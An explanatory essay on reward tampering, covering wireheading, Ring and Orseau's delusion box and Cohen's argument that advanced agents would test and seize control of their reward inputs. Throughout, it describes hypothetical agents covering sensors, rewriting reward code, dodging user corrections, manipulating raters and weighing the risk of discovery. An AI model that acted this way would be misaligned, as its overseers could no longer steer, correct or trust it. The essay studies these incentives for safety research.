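# Reward tampering: why agents that maximise observed reward may take control of their own sensors

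## What are reward, observation and tampering?

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with the process that computes or delivers its own reward. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to maximise a number called the reward. Designers choose this number because they expect it to track something they want. An agent that can interfere with the process that produces the number can raise it directly, whether or not the designers get anything they wanted.

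Suppose the designers of a cleaning robot want a clean room. They cannot measure cleanliness directly, so they fit a camera and give the robot more reward the less dirt the camera sees. The robot can then earn full reward either by cleaning the room or by hanging a cloth over the lens. This example is adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, in which a robot that earns reward for not seeing messes closes its eyes.

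### The loop

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything those actions affect. After each action the environment changes, and the agent receives data about the environment's state, but not the state itself, before acting again. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, divide these data into an observation, such as a robot's camera picture, and a reward, which they assume lies between 0 and 1. Because both reach the agent from outside, "observation" can also refer to the two together.

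A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action, given what it has done and observed so far. Some agents build an explicit model of the environment and plan inside it. Others learn only an estimate of how much reward each available action will lead to. The yardstick is the same for both, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

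Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ is the one after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. The agent gives more weight to later rewards as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and counts only the next reward when $\gamma = 0$.

Some invented figures show what the sum comes to for each of the robot's two options. Suppose the robot gets 1 at every step when the picture shows no dirt and 0 otherwise, that $\gamma$ is 0.99, and that cleaning takes ten steps. A robot that cleans gets nothing for ten steps and 1 at every step afterwards, which comes to about 90 if we assume, in favour of cleaning, that the room stays clean. A robot that covers the lens with its first action gets 1 from the start, which comes to 100, whether or not the floor is clean. If the only cloth is thirty steps away, covering the lens is worth about 74, and the robot does better to clean, at least until the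 dirt starts coming back.

### Reward as a physical signal

Textbooks define the reward as outside the agent's control. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. They include the reward computation because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily". This is a reasonable description of a program that plays a board game inside a simulator, but it is still a stipulation that someone has to make true.

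The robot's reward depends on a chain of physical parts. Light from the floor passes through a lens and strikes a chip, which turns it into voltages. A cable carries these to a computer, where a program counts the dirty pixels and stores the resulting number in memory for the learning algorithm to read. All of these parts are in the same building as the robot, which has wheels and an arm and may be able to reach and alter them. If the designers put a lid over the computer, the robot might be able to remove it. Everitt and Hutter point out that the usual formalisms treat the agent as separate from its environment, which real agents rarely are, and that an intelligent agent may therefore be able to modify its own reward function through its actions.

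Once the reward signal has a path to the agent, two quantities that the textbook treats as one can differ. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call them the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, and the observed reward, which the agent receives. A standard agent maximises the observed reward. If $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, the observed reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ represents the settings of the reward function installed at that step. The intended reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, which scores the same state with the settings the designers should have installed.

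### Four ways to an undeserved score

Reward hacking is the broad term for scoring highly without doing what the designers intended, and it covers some quite different things.

A robot can earn reward in ways its designers did not intend without touching its machinery. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out, it may make messes in order to clean them. The camera and the program work, but the designers have specified the wrong quantity to reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an exact condition for a small case of this kind. A robot chooses which rooms to clean, and the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3. A simplified stand-in for those values scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although their true worth is 2.5 against 3, so a robot that follows the stand-in can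 leave the kitchen dirty. In that setting, reward hacking is possible exactly when there are two sets of rooms that the true reward and the stand-in rank in strictly opposite orders. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "gaming" and don't count it as tampering.

The robot could instead rewrite the program that counts dirty pixels so that the program returns the maximum whatever the picture shows. This is tampering with the reward function, because the agent changes $\Theta_t$. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a toy world of rocks and diamonds, where the user wants diamonds in a goal area. Two settings, each either −1 or +1, determine what a diamond and a rock are worth, and initially they wrongly reward rocks. The user corrects the settings if the agent walks past, but the agent can also flip them itself by stepping on the tiles that hold them. The best policy for a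 standard agent is to set both to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds. Dodging the user to avoid a correction also counts as tampering, even though it leaves the reward function unchanged.

Covering the lens with a cloth doesn't change the program the designers wrote. The program still runs correctly, but its input is now a picture of the cloth. This is input tampering, and it works because a reward function has access only to a sensor's measurement of $S_t$, never to $S_t$ itself. For example, in one of the test worlds of *MONA* (2025), the agent can push a box in front of the camera that is meant to monitor it.

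Suppose, finally, that the designers drop the camera and have the owner of the house rate the robot each evening. Part of the channel is now a person, and the robot might learn to ask for its rating when the owner is in a good mood, or to steer the owner away from the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues call influence on the feedback that trains a reward function "feedback tampering". They class it as tampering with the function, since the ratings determine what the function becomes. That fits systems that learn a reward function from human judgements. If the owner's rating is itself the reward, misleading the owner seems more like covering the camera's lens than changing the reward function. As a possible existing case, Everitt and colleagues cite, with the qualification "if true", the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state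 to get more "likes".

The borders between these categories are not sharp. A robot that sweeps dirt under the rug has touched neither its camera nor its program, but it has interfered with what the camera can record. Whether this is gaming or input tampering depends on what the designers assumed when they chose the camera. Everitt and colleagues accept that their own definition of reward-function tampering also depends on the designers' assumptions. It requires a decision about which part of the world counts as the reward function, and a list of the conditions under which the designers expected that function to match their intentions. A description of the environment's states and transitions is not enough to identify tampering without them.

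Bad specifications are a large subject of their own. The argument here is about tampering, especially the cloth over the lens, because that problem can arise even when the specification is perfect. The designers can write exactly the right function of the state of the room, but its input still has to come from a camera.

### Rats, wires and a borrowed word

The older name for tampering is wireheading, which refers to a wire implanted in a rat's brain. In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds pressed a switch to stimulate a rat's brain through an electrode each time it entered one corner of its enclosure. He recalls in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that the rat left the corner but came back sooner each time, until it stayed there. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then gave rats a lever that delivered the current, and published the results as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical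 stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). According to *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a post on the neuroscience blog NeuWrite West, they compared three-hour periods in which the lever worked with half-hour periods in which it did nothing. Olds and Milner described the resulting control over the animal's behaviour as "extreme" for electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain.

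Later experiments supported that choice of word. Rats whose pedal did nothing pressed it about five times an hour or less once they were used to the box. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports rates as high as 7,000 an hour at the most effective sites when the pedal delivered current. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal and tolerated far more painful shocks than hungry rats would for food. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes another experiment, in which rats had 45 minutes a day to eat. When they could choose the current instead during that time, they gave up food almost entirely and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

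Retellings tend to exaggerate these results. Everitt and colleagues say the rats forgot to eat and sleep, but the rat that pressed for 26 hours then slept, and started again at the same rate when it woke. Olds found no satiation with electrodes in the hypothalamus, but some rats with electrodes further forward slowed down sharply. One pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in a whole day when it had the pedal all day.

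The word "wirehead" seems to come from science fiction. People usually credit Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, about a man with a wire in his pleasure centre. However, a contributor to the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* looked through the novella and found "current addiction" there, but "wirehead" only in a later Niven story. Someone in the thread also says, from memory, that William Burroughs used the word earlier, so it is unclear who coined it.

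Writers on AI then adopted the word "wireheading" without agreeing on which part of the channel it named. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses it to mean shortcutting the reward sensor. Everitt and colleagues (2021) apply it to tampering with the reward program or its output, and they include the rats as an example. That seems right, because the electrode acted where the brain registers reward, while the rat's eyes and nose still sensed the cage accurately. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, nevertheless calls the rat's bar a precise analogy for a reinforcement learner that tampers with its own observations, because in both cases an action raises the agent's reward directly. He adds that no equally precise analogy exists for agents without a reward signal, such as one whose goal is defined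 over its own model of the world.

Two further differences matter more for what the rat experiments can show. First, the experimenters implanted the electrode, ran the wire and put the pedal where the rat was bound to tread on it, so the rats were pursuing something they had already felt. They did so with some purpose, since they ran a maze straight to the pedal on the first run of the day, before receiving any current that day. But no rat inferred from the layout of the laboratory that a wire to its brain would be worth having, and the worry about artificial agents is largely about that kind of inference. Second, the rats were heading for starvation, which would have ended the pressing, whereas an agent that really maximised a sum of future rewards would count its own breakdown as a loss.

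Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a version of the argument that involves inference. It concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, which weighs computable hypotheses about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Yudkowsky argued that such an agent would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to use that channel to train it to do. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation. But *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay written partly from Yudkowsky's point of view, observes that any computable approximation and its reward channel would be physical objects that their surroundings could affect.

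Hutter acknowledged in his own book that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. But he thought that where reward serves survival, AIXI would probably not hack the reward feedback directly, since doing so was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. The disagreement therefore depends on what the agent expects to happen to its reward after it takes over the channel. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised a version of that question with a hypothetical device they called the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it.

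## Why would a reward maximiser take over its own inputs?

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave an agent closely modelled on AIXI the power to change its own inputs and worked out whether it would use that power under each of four goals. They chose an incomputable agent, which nobody can build, because only such an agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy. If it feeds itself a made-up reward, the cause can't be poor planning.

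### How AIXI chooses

AIXI starts with almost no information about the world that produces its observations and rewards. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and output the observations and rewards that follow, so each program is a complete description of a possible world. AIXI considers all such programs. A program $\ell$ bits long gets a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI discards any program whose output doesn't match the observations and rewards it receives. The weights of the remaining programs determine the probabilities of future observations and rewards.

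To choose an action, AIXI works through every possible future up to the end of its lifetime and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole rule on one line, but it is easier to follow in two. Let $a$ be a series of actions and $x$ the series of observations and rewards that comes back. The first line adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that output $x$ when given $a$:

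$$W(x\mid a)=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a)=x}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The second line uses these weights to pick the action for the present step $k$:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}W(x\mid a)\,R$$

Here $R$ is the total reward from step $k$ to the final step $m$. At each step, the maximum selects the best action and the sum averages over the environment's possible responses.

No agent gets a higher average reward than AIXI across all computable worlds with these weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that this does not make AIXI the best agent in every world.

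*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist" and compares it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. AIXI assumes that nothing in the world will overwrite its policy, but it can still model tampering with its inputs, because the robot's camera and cable are part of that world. A program in which some action changes what the camera reports is as ordinary a hypothesis as one in which some action opens a door.

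Ring and Orseau generalise this agent by replacing the reward with a utility function $u$, which gives any history of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1. A horizon function $w$ sets how much each future step counts, and $\rho$ stands for the agent's probabilities. The agent takes the action with the highest value, where

$$v(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(hao),\qquad v(h)=w\,u(h)+\max_{a}v(ha)$$

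The value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is the average value of the longer histories that might result. The value of a history is its own weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. Hibbard (2011) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments work for any $\rho$, so they do not depend on AIXI's preference for short programs. They rely on $u$ taking as its input the stream of data that has gone into and out of the agent.

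### The box

Ring and Orseau split the world into an inner environment and a delusion box that stands between it and the agent. For the cleaning robot, the inner environment would contain the room, the dirt and the designers. The inner environment sends out an observation $o^e$. The box applies a function $d$ to this observation and passes on $o = d(o^e)$, which is all the agent receives.

The agent writes the program that the box runs. Each of its actions is a pair $\langle d, a^e\rangle$, where $d$ is that program and $a^e$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. At first the box runs the identity function, which lets everything through unchanged, so an agent that leaves it alone is in the usual reinforcement learning loop.

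A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. Ring and Orseau use it as an abstraction of real shortcuts, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out the reward. Everitt and colleagues include it among their hypothetical examples of input tampering.

### The reward-seeker's threshold

The reward-seeking agent's utility is the reward in its latest observation, and it weights a fixed number of future steps equally. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum, and Statement 1 of the paper is that it will do so. If the agent were certain that the box existed, this would follow immediately, because doing the task without the box almost never yields the maximum reward at every step. A calculation is needed because the agent may be unsure that the box exists.

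Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $r$ the average reward per step that it expects from honest work. An attempt to use the box is worth at least $P$ per step, because it pays 1 if the box exists and cannot pay less than 0 if it doesn't. Honest work is worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$. This figure allows $r$ if the box exists and, as generously as possible, the full 1 if it doesn't. So the agent uses the box no later than the point at which

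$$P > Pr + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

For any $r$ below 1 the threshold is also below 1, so enough evidence for the box will always carry the agent past it.

The bound is conservative. It rests on the assumption that, in a world without a box, honest work yields the maximum reward and a failed attempt yields nothing. A more balanced assumption, which is not in the paper, is that honest work yields $r$ whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt still yields nothing. The agent then uses the box whenever $P$ exceeds $r$.

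| Honest reward $r$ | Uses the box at the latest when $P$ exceeds $1/(2-r)$ | Threshold if honest work pays $r$ in either case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

On either assumption, designers can delay the takeover by giving high reward for honest work, but they can't prevent it this way unless honest work receives the maximum reward every time.

"Delusion" is a poor word for what happens to this agent, because it needs to change only the reward and can leave the rest of the observation as it was. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, but add that, unlike a human user, it keeps its capacity to reason and to receive information from the world. The robot's camera could still show a filthy floor, and the robot could draw the right conclusions about it, without affecting the robot's utility, which depends only on the reward.

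The agent also still sends an ordinary action $a^e$ at every step, but its reward no longer depends on which one it sends, so the designers can no longer use reward to steer it. The paper breaks ties by lexicographic order, so an agent that was sure the box determined its reward would in effect take whichever action came first in the list.

Ring and Orseau call their reasoning "arguments" more often than proofs, and Hibbard says the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. For the reward-seeker, the gap between the argument and a proof has turned out to be small. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a similar result for the optimal policy when the workings of the environment are known. They assume that one manipulating action is available in every state and always yields an observed reward of 1, and that every task-focused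 action yields at most some $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1 on average.

Suppose the agent does one step of honest work, earning at most $r_{\text{task}}$. From whatever state follows, it can start manipulating and collect the maximum from then on, but it could have done the same after manipulating now. The honest step therefore gains nothing later and loses at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ now. This holds for every discount factor, even 0, so a short-sighted agent manipulates just as a far-sighted one does. The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the agent can always manipulate its reward without penalty. Under that assumption, only an agent that already earns the maximum has a reason not to manipulate.

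### Agents without a reward signal

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 at the step when it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step. It recognises the goal from its observations alone, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. Statement 2 is that it will also use the box. Let $|o^+|$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal, and $l$ the number of actions it takes to reach the goal honestly. Programming the box to output that string is worth more than $P\cdot 2^{-|o^+|}$, while honest work is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

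$$P > 2^{\,|o^+|-l}$$

Suppose the robot's goal is one picture of a clean floor and cleaning takes ten steps. Then $|o^+|$ is 1, $l$ is 10, and the threshold is $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2 per cent. A robot that thought the box almost certainly did not exist would still try it first. If cleaning took only one step, the same as the length of the string, the threshold would be 1 and the box would offer no advantage.

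The agent is this willing to try for the box mostly because its discount factor is one half. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same reasoning gives a threshold of $0.99^9$, or about 91 per cent. That calculation is not in the paper. Like the paper's own inequality, it does not count the agent's option to clean the floor after a failed attempt, which favours trying for the box.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The argument for Statement 3, that this agent too will use the box, depends on how fast it learns. It makes about $-\log \rho(q)$ errors before it learns environment $q$, because each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining possibilities. It therefore makes fewer errors in learning simple or probable things than in learning complicated ones. The claim "there is a box" covers a whole class of environments,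 so it has more weight than any single environment in the class, including the true one.

Suppose, for illustration, that environments with a box have one sixteenth of the total weight and the true environment has $2^{-100}$. The agent then needs about four errors to become convinced that there is a box and about a hundred to learn how its world works. Long before it understands the world, it can make the box output a predictable sequence, such as an endless row of zeros, and never make another error.

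Unlike the reward-seeker, the goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace all their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau find this closer to human drug use. These agents' use of the box also shows that the problem isn't limited to agents that receive a reward signal. An agent that scores itself on its observations has a reason to use the box whenever the box can produce higher-scoring observations than the world does.

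### The agent that leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is $-\rho(h)$, the negative of the total weight of all programs still consistent with its history $h$, so it looks for observations that will rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It counts this utility only at one fixed distance in the future.

A box running the agent's own program is a poor source of observations that rule out environments. If the agent programs the box to show a row of zeros, it will see zeros whatever the inner environment is like, so they rule out none of the environments that contain a box and have fitted the history so far. In the paper's terms, the agent cannot use the box to push the remaining weight below that of the whole class of environments with a box, but unaltered observations can push it lower, towards the weight of the true environment alone. Statement 4 is that the optimal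 knowledge-seeker will not "consistently" use the box, so it may still use it occasionally.

Ring and Orseau argue this claim only for the optimal, non-learning version of the agent, which plans with complete knowledge of the true environment but measures its progress as if it had none. They say only that they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, gives some support for that expectation by proving that a learning knowledge-seeker becomes optimal in the long run for a certain class of horizon functions. However, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the known guarantee for this kind of agent covers deterministic environments, and the agent does badly in environments with randomness because noise distracts it.

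Noise could also come from the box. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box only if the box's programs cannot generate random observations. This agent gives high scores to improbable observations, and a box with a source of random numbers would produce them forever.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents in small grid worlds, includes a tile next to the starting point that produces random observations. Two agents designed to seek improbable observations stayed to watch the tile and stopped exploring.

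Changing the definition of knowledge fixes this. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that scores observations by how much they change its beliefs, and shows that it does not treat noise as information. In *AIXIjs*, that agent ignored the noisy tile. In another maze, where the only noise came from an unreliable reward dispenser, it visited about 99 per cent of the reachable tiles in 200 steps, compared with 87 and 73 per cent for the two agents that watched noise.

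Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. That seems premature, because few people want a machine that only learns. A robot whose only goal is to learn about a room has no reason to clean it. Hibbard similarly objects that knowledge-seeking agents have a very specialised utility function, and that designers need a method for agents with all sorts of purposes. He proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world.

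### When control has a price

In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent sends the box its program along with its ordinary action, so taking control uses no time and carries no risk. Everitt and Hutter's later model is closer to the robot's situation. The agent's action changes the state of the world, and each state has its own function that may distort the reward. To receive a constant reward of 1, the agent has to bring about a state in which the sensor always reports 1, just as the robot has to fetch the cloth.

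The 2011 paper has no case with a cost, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose the agent counts $T$ steps equally, taking control uses up $k$ of them without reward, and every step after that pays 1. Taking control then earns $T-k$ and honest work earns $rT$, so taking control is better when

$$k < T(1-r)$$

With $r = 0.6$ and 100 steps to go, the agent gets more reward by taking over its sensor if the takeover lasts fewer than 40 steps. With only 5 steps to go, the takeover must last fewer than 2. The limit is 40% of the remaining steps in both cases, but a real obstacle takes a fixed number of steps to overcome. A lid that takes 20 steps to unscrew fully protects the sensor from an agent with 5 steps to go, but hardly protects it from one with 100.

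If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent with no reward, the condition becomes $k < T(1-r/p)$. At $r = 0.6$ and $p = 0.8$, the limit on $k$ falls from 40 steps to 25. If $p \le r$, the attempt isn't worthwhile, however long the future is.

The incentive to tamper also depends on how much reward tampering yields. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a formal result that rewiring the reward beats every course of action without tampering, but the result assumes that the rewired reward is more than twice as large as any legitimate one. Under that assumption, an agent could use half of its remaining time to take over its reward and still collect more than it would have without tampering.

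In an extreme example from *AIXIjs*, an agent in a grid world can visit a tile that lets it replace all its rewards with the largest number the program can safely handle, about $10^{16}$. The software's ordinary dispensers give a reward of 100, so almost any walk to the tile would be worth it if the agent knew about it and could plan that far ahead. An agent whose reward cannot exceed 1, and which already gets 0.9 without tampering, has much less to gain.

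Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment cannot access the program the agent sends to the box, so no one in the room can notice the tampering and respond. Suppose instead that each step of tampering carries a 1 per cent risk of discovery, after which the agent gets nothing for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, tampering is worth about 50 and honest work at $r = 0.6$ is worth 60, so the agent does better by working honestly. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, tampering is worth about 91. These figures are again not from the paper, but they suggest that moderately good supervision could reverse the result for an agent that earns a decent reward honestly, provided the agent can't disable the supervision along with the sensor.

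Hutter doubted that AIXI would hack its reward, because doing so would threaten its survival, which is consistent with the same calculation. In 2012 he still answered "likely no", but now referred readers to Ring and Orseau's work. His answer assumes that taking control shortens the agent's future. The delusion box alone does not shorten it, but Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can overwrite, and argue that the reward-seeker then behaves like an agent that only tries to survive.

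### Finding the box

These calculations apply only once the agent thinks there may be a box. At the start, it does not know that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored and that $P$ is "as high as needed". In Hibbard's version of the point, the agent can raise $P$ as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

An agent that can explore may still decide not to, because a reward maximiser tries something new only if it expects to get more reward by doing so. *AIXIjs* describes an agent that initially believed the neighbouring squares were very probably traps. It would have lost 5 points a step for ever in a trap, compared with 1 point a step in the corner. The agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never found out that there were no traps. Similarly, a robot would leave its camera alone if it initially believed strongly enough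 that touching it would be ruinous.

This safety would be fragile, because it lasts only while the agent gets no evidence about the camera by other means, and such evidence is easy to come by. A curtain might blow across the lens and the reward go up. Or the robot might learn from a manual, or from watching an engineer, how its camera connects to its reward, and so become confident that the box exists without experimenting. A more capable agent should need fewer hints. It only needs to learn that the box exists, because the threshold $1/(2-r)$ does not depend on what the reward was meant to track.

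## Can evidence teach the agent what the reward was meant to track?

Designers might hope to teach the agent what its reward stands for. If the cleaning robot understood that its designers cared about the floor and not the picture, it might leave the lens alone, even if it was sure that a cloth would work. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the agent can't learn this from observations. Suppose the designers send a large reward to show that something about the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the reward being sent, and nothing it could observe would prove it wrong.

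### The box and the camera

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, the paper's first author, explains the argument with a thought experiment that removes most other difficulties. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, so nobody can have specified the wrong goal. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world and must learn how its actions affect the number.

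Cohen had seen no convincing proposal for turning a written instruction, such as "make the world better", into a program that picks actions as the writer intended, though he didn't call it impossible. Chatbots do act on written instructions, but developers train them partly with rewards based on human judgements, and those rewards must also reach the chatbot through a channel.

After a while the agent has a long record of rewards, and at least two models fit it. On the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal model, it equals the number in front of the camera. "Distal" means far from the agent's own computation and "proximal" means close to it. Other models use other points along the same chain, such as the number sent down the wire after the program has read the picture.

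More experience of the same kind doesn't help the agent choose. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two models after some data are

$$\frac{P(\text{proximal}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{distal}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{proximal})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{distal})}.$$

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models predict every reward equally well. The last factor is then 1, so even a million more steps without tampering would not change the odds.

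The agent can tell the two models apart by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The program reads the paper and the agent receives 1, which refutes the distal model. The agent then maximises the number its camera sees, as Cohen and Hutter describe in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*.

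No experiment of this kind can favour the distal model over the camera model, because a change to the box reaches the agent only through the camera. An experiment could refute the camera model, for instance if the agent fed a false number into the wire, but the agent would then only move to a model that places the reward even closer to itself. The rule "reward is whatever number arrives" fits every reward the agent could receive.

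Cohen thinks earlier arguments about AI risk missed that the agent initially considers both models possible. If it had settled on the distal model, it would have worked to improve the world, because in this thought experiment nothing else raises the number on the box. A competent planner has reason to find out which model is right, even though it starts with no wish to tamper.

### Would the agent run the test?

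The argument needs four assumptions to conclude that the agent would use the sheet of paper. Two more concern whether it could then seize control and keep it. Cohen defends all six in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as people do. Cohen's main example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, each one 50 times. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays finding out what earns points. He also imagines an agent that talks to a depressed patient. It could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it was at least as good as the therapist at guessing the source of the patient's depression.

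Some tasks don't require an agent to think about where its reward comes from. Cohen accepts that an agent could collect reward at a superhuman rate in chess just by trying to win. Some critics deny that trained systems aim at reward at all, but that is a separate dispute. Theory partly supports the assumption that an agent will reason about the source of its reward. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to tasks with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. However, the paper leaves out the reward function and gives the agent its goals as logical formulas, so the agent never has to guess where a reward came from. The assumption therefore seems safe for an agent that must work out new goals from feedback as it goes along, but doubtful for one with a single fixed task.

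Assumption 2 is that the agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding. Cohen says it shouldn't bother testing two hypotheses if one is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter. He defends the assumption by arguing that an agent could hardly act very competently in the world if it chose badly what to find out. One argument against it is that Cohen himself has designed a theoretical agent that violates it. He thinks ordinary progress is unlikely to produce such an agent without a special effort, but allows that training a system to stay close to imitating people might do so by accident.

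Assumption 3 is that the agent has no large inductive bias against the proximal model. An inductive bias is a tendency to favour some hypotheses before seeing any data, as AIXI favours short programs. An agent can meet this assumption without favouring the proximal model, as long as it doesn't dismiss it from the outset.

Cohen concedes that a chess program would probably fail this assumption. For a system that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a very simple theory. The rival theory is more complex because it includes a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a reward that depends on what the computer records. A rational chess program would take the first theory, the distal model, for granted and not investigate further. It would also struggle to investigate, since its only actions are moves on the board. The same could hold in other small artificial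 worlds, including some useful ones. Cohen mentions AlphaTensor, a system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices.

He expects the bias to shrink once an agent works in the real world. An agent with economically useful tasks has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so it needs little extra to represent the hypothesis that reward depends on what a camera sees. He adds that people find this hypothesis reasonable, and that an agent which ruled it out without evidence would probably rule out many other reasonable ones and be less competent as a result.

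Humans don't fit that last argument well. In a later podcast interview for the Center for AI Policy, Cohen granted that the third assumption is much less plausible for humans, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they chose. He suspects in the essay that innate drives are part of the reason, but says in the interview that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain it. But people are still good at forming hypotheses, so a strong preference for the world over the signal can evidently coexist with general competence, even if nobody knows how to give a machine that preference.

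### The price of a test

Assumption 4 is that the agent can run experiments to separate the two models while losing little reward, and that the expected loss looks small whichever model is true. Briefly covering the camera with the sheet of paper is one such experiment. If the distal model is true, the agent loses almost nothing, because covering the camera doesn't change the number on the box. If the proximal model is true, the agent gains reward. Cohen argues that anyone who denies the assumption must show that no such experiment exists, even among those an extremely able agent might think of.

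How cheap is cheap enough depends on how long the agent expects to benefit from the answer. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the proximal model, $g$ the extra reward per step that it could get by controlling the camera's view, $T$ the number of steps left, and $c$ the cost of the test in reward. The test is worthwhile when

$$p\,g\,T>c.$$

Here is an example with invented figures, not Cohen's. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step and control would earn 1, so $g$ is 0.4. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 0.001, and running the test loses 1 unit of reward, the most the agent can earn in one step. Over 100 steps the expected gain is 0.04, so the agent should leave the camera alone. Over 100,000 steps the expected gain is 40, so it should run the test. The expected gain equals the loss at 2,500 steps.

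In Ring and Orseau's calculation, an agent with the same honest reward might not try to use the box until it thought there was a 71 per cent chance that the box existed. The calculation compares a whole future of trying to use the box with a whole future of honest work. An agent that can run a brief test risks only what it would lose during the test, so a probability of one in a thousand may be enough for it to try.

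The same arithmetic shows how large a bias against the proximal model would have to be to deter the test. In AIXI's weighting, a probability of about 0.001 corresponds to ten extra bits of program length, and each further bit doubles the number of steps needed to justify the test. With forty extra bits, the test would need about 2.7 trillion steps to be justified. A bias large enough to protect the camera for any practical lifetime is therefore possible in principle, but nobody knows how many extra bits the proximal model would need in a real system.

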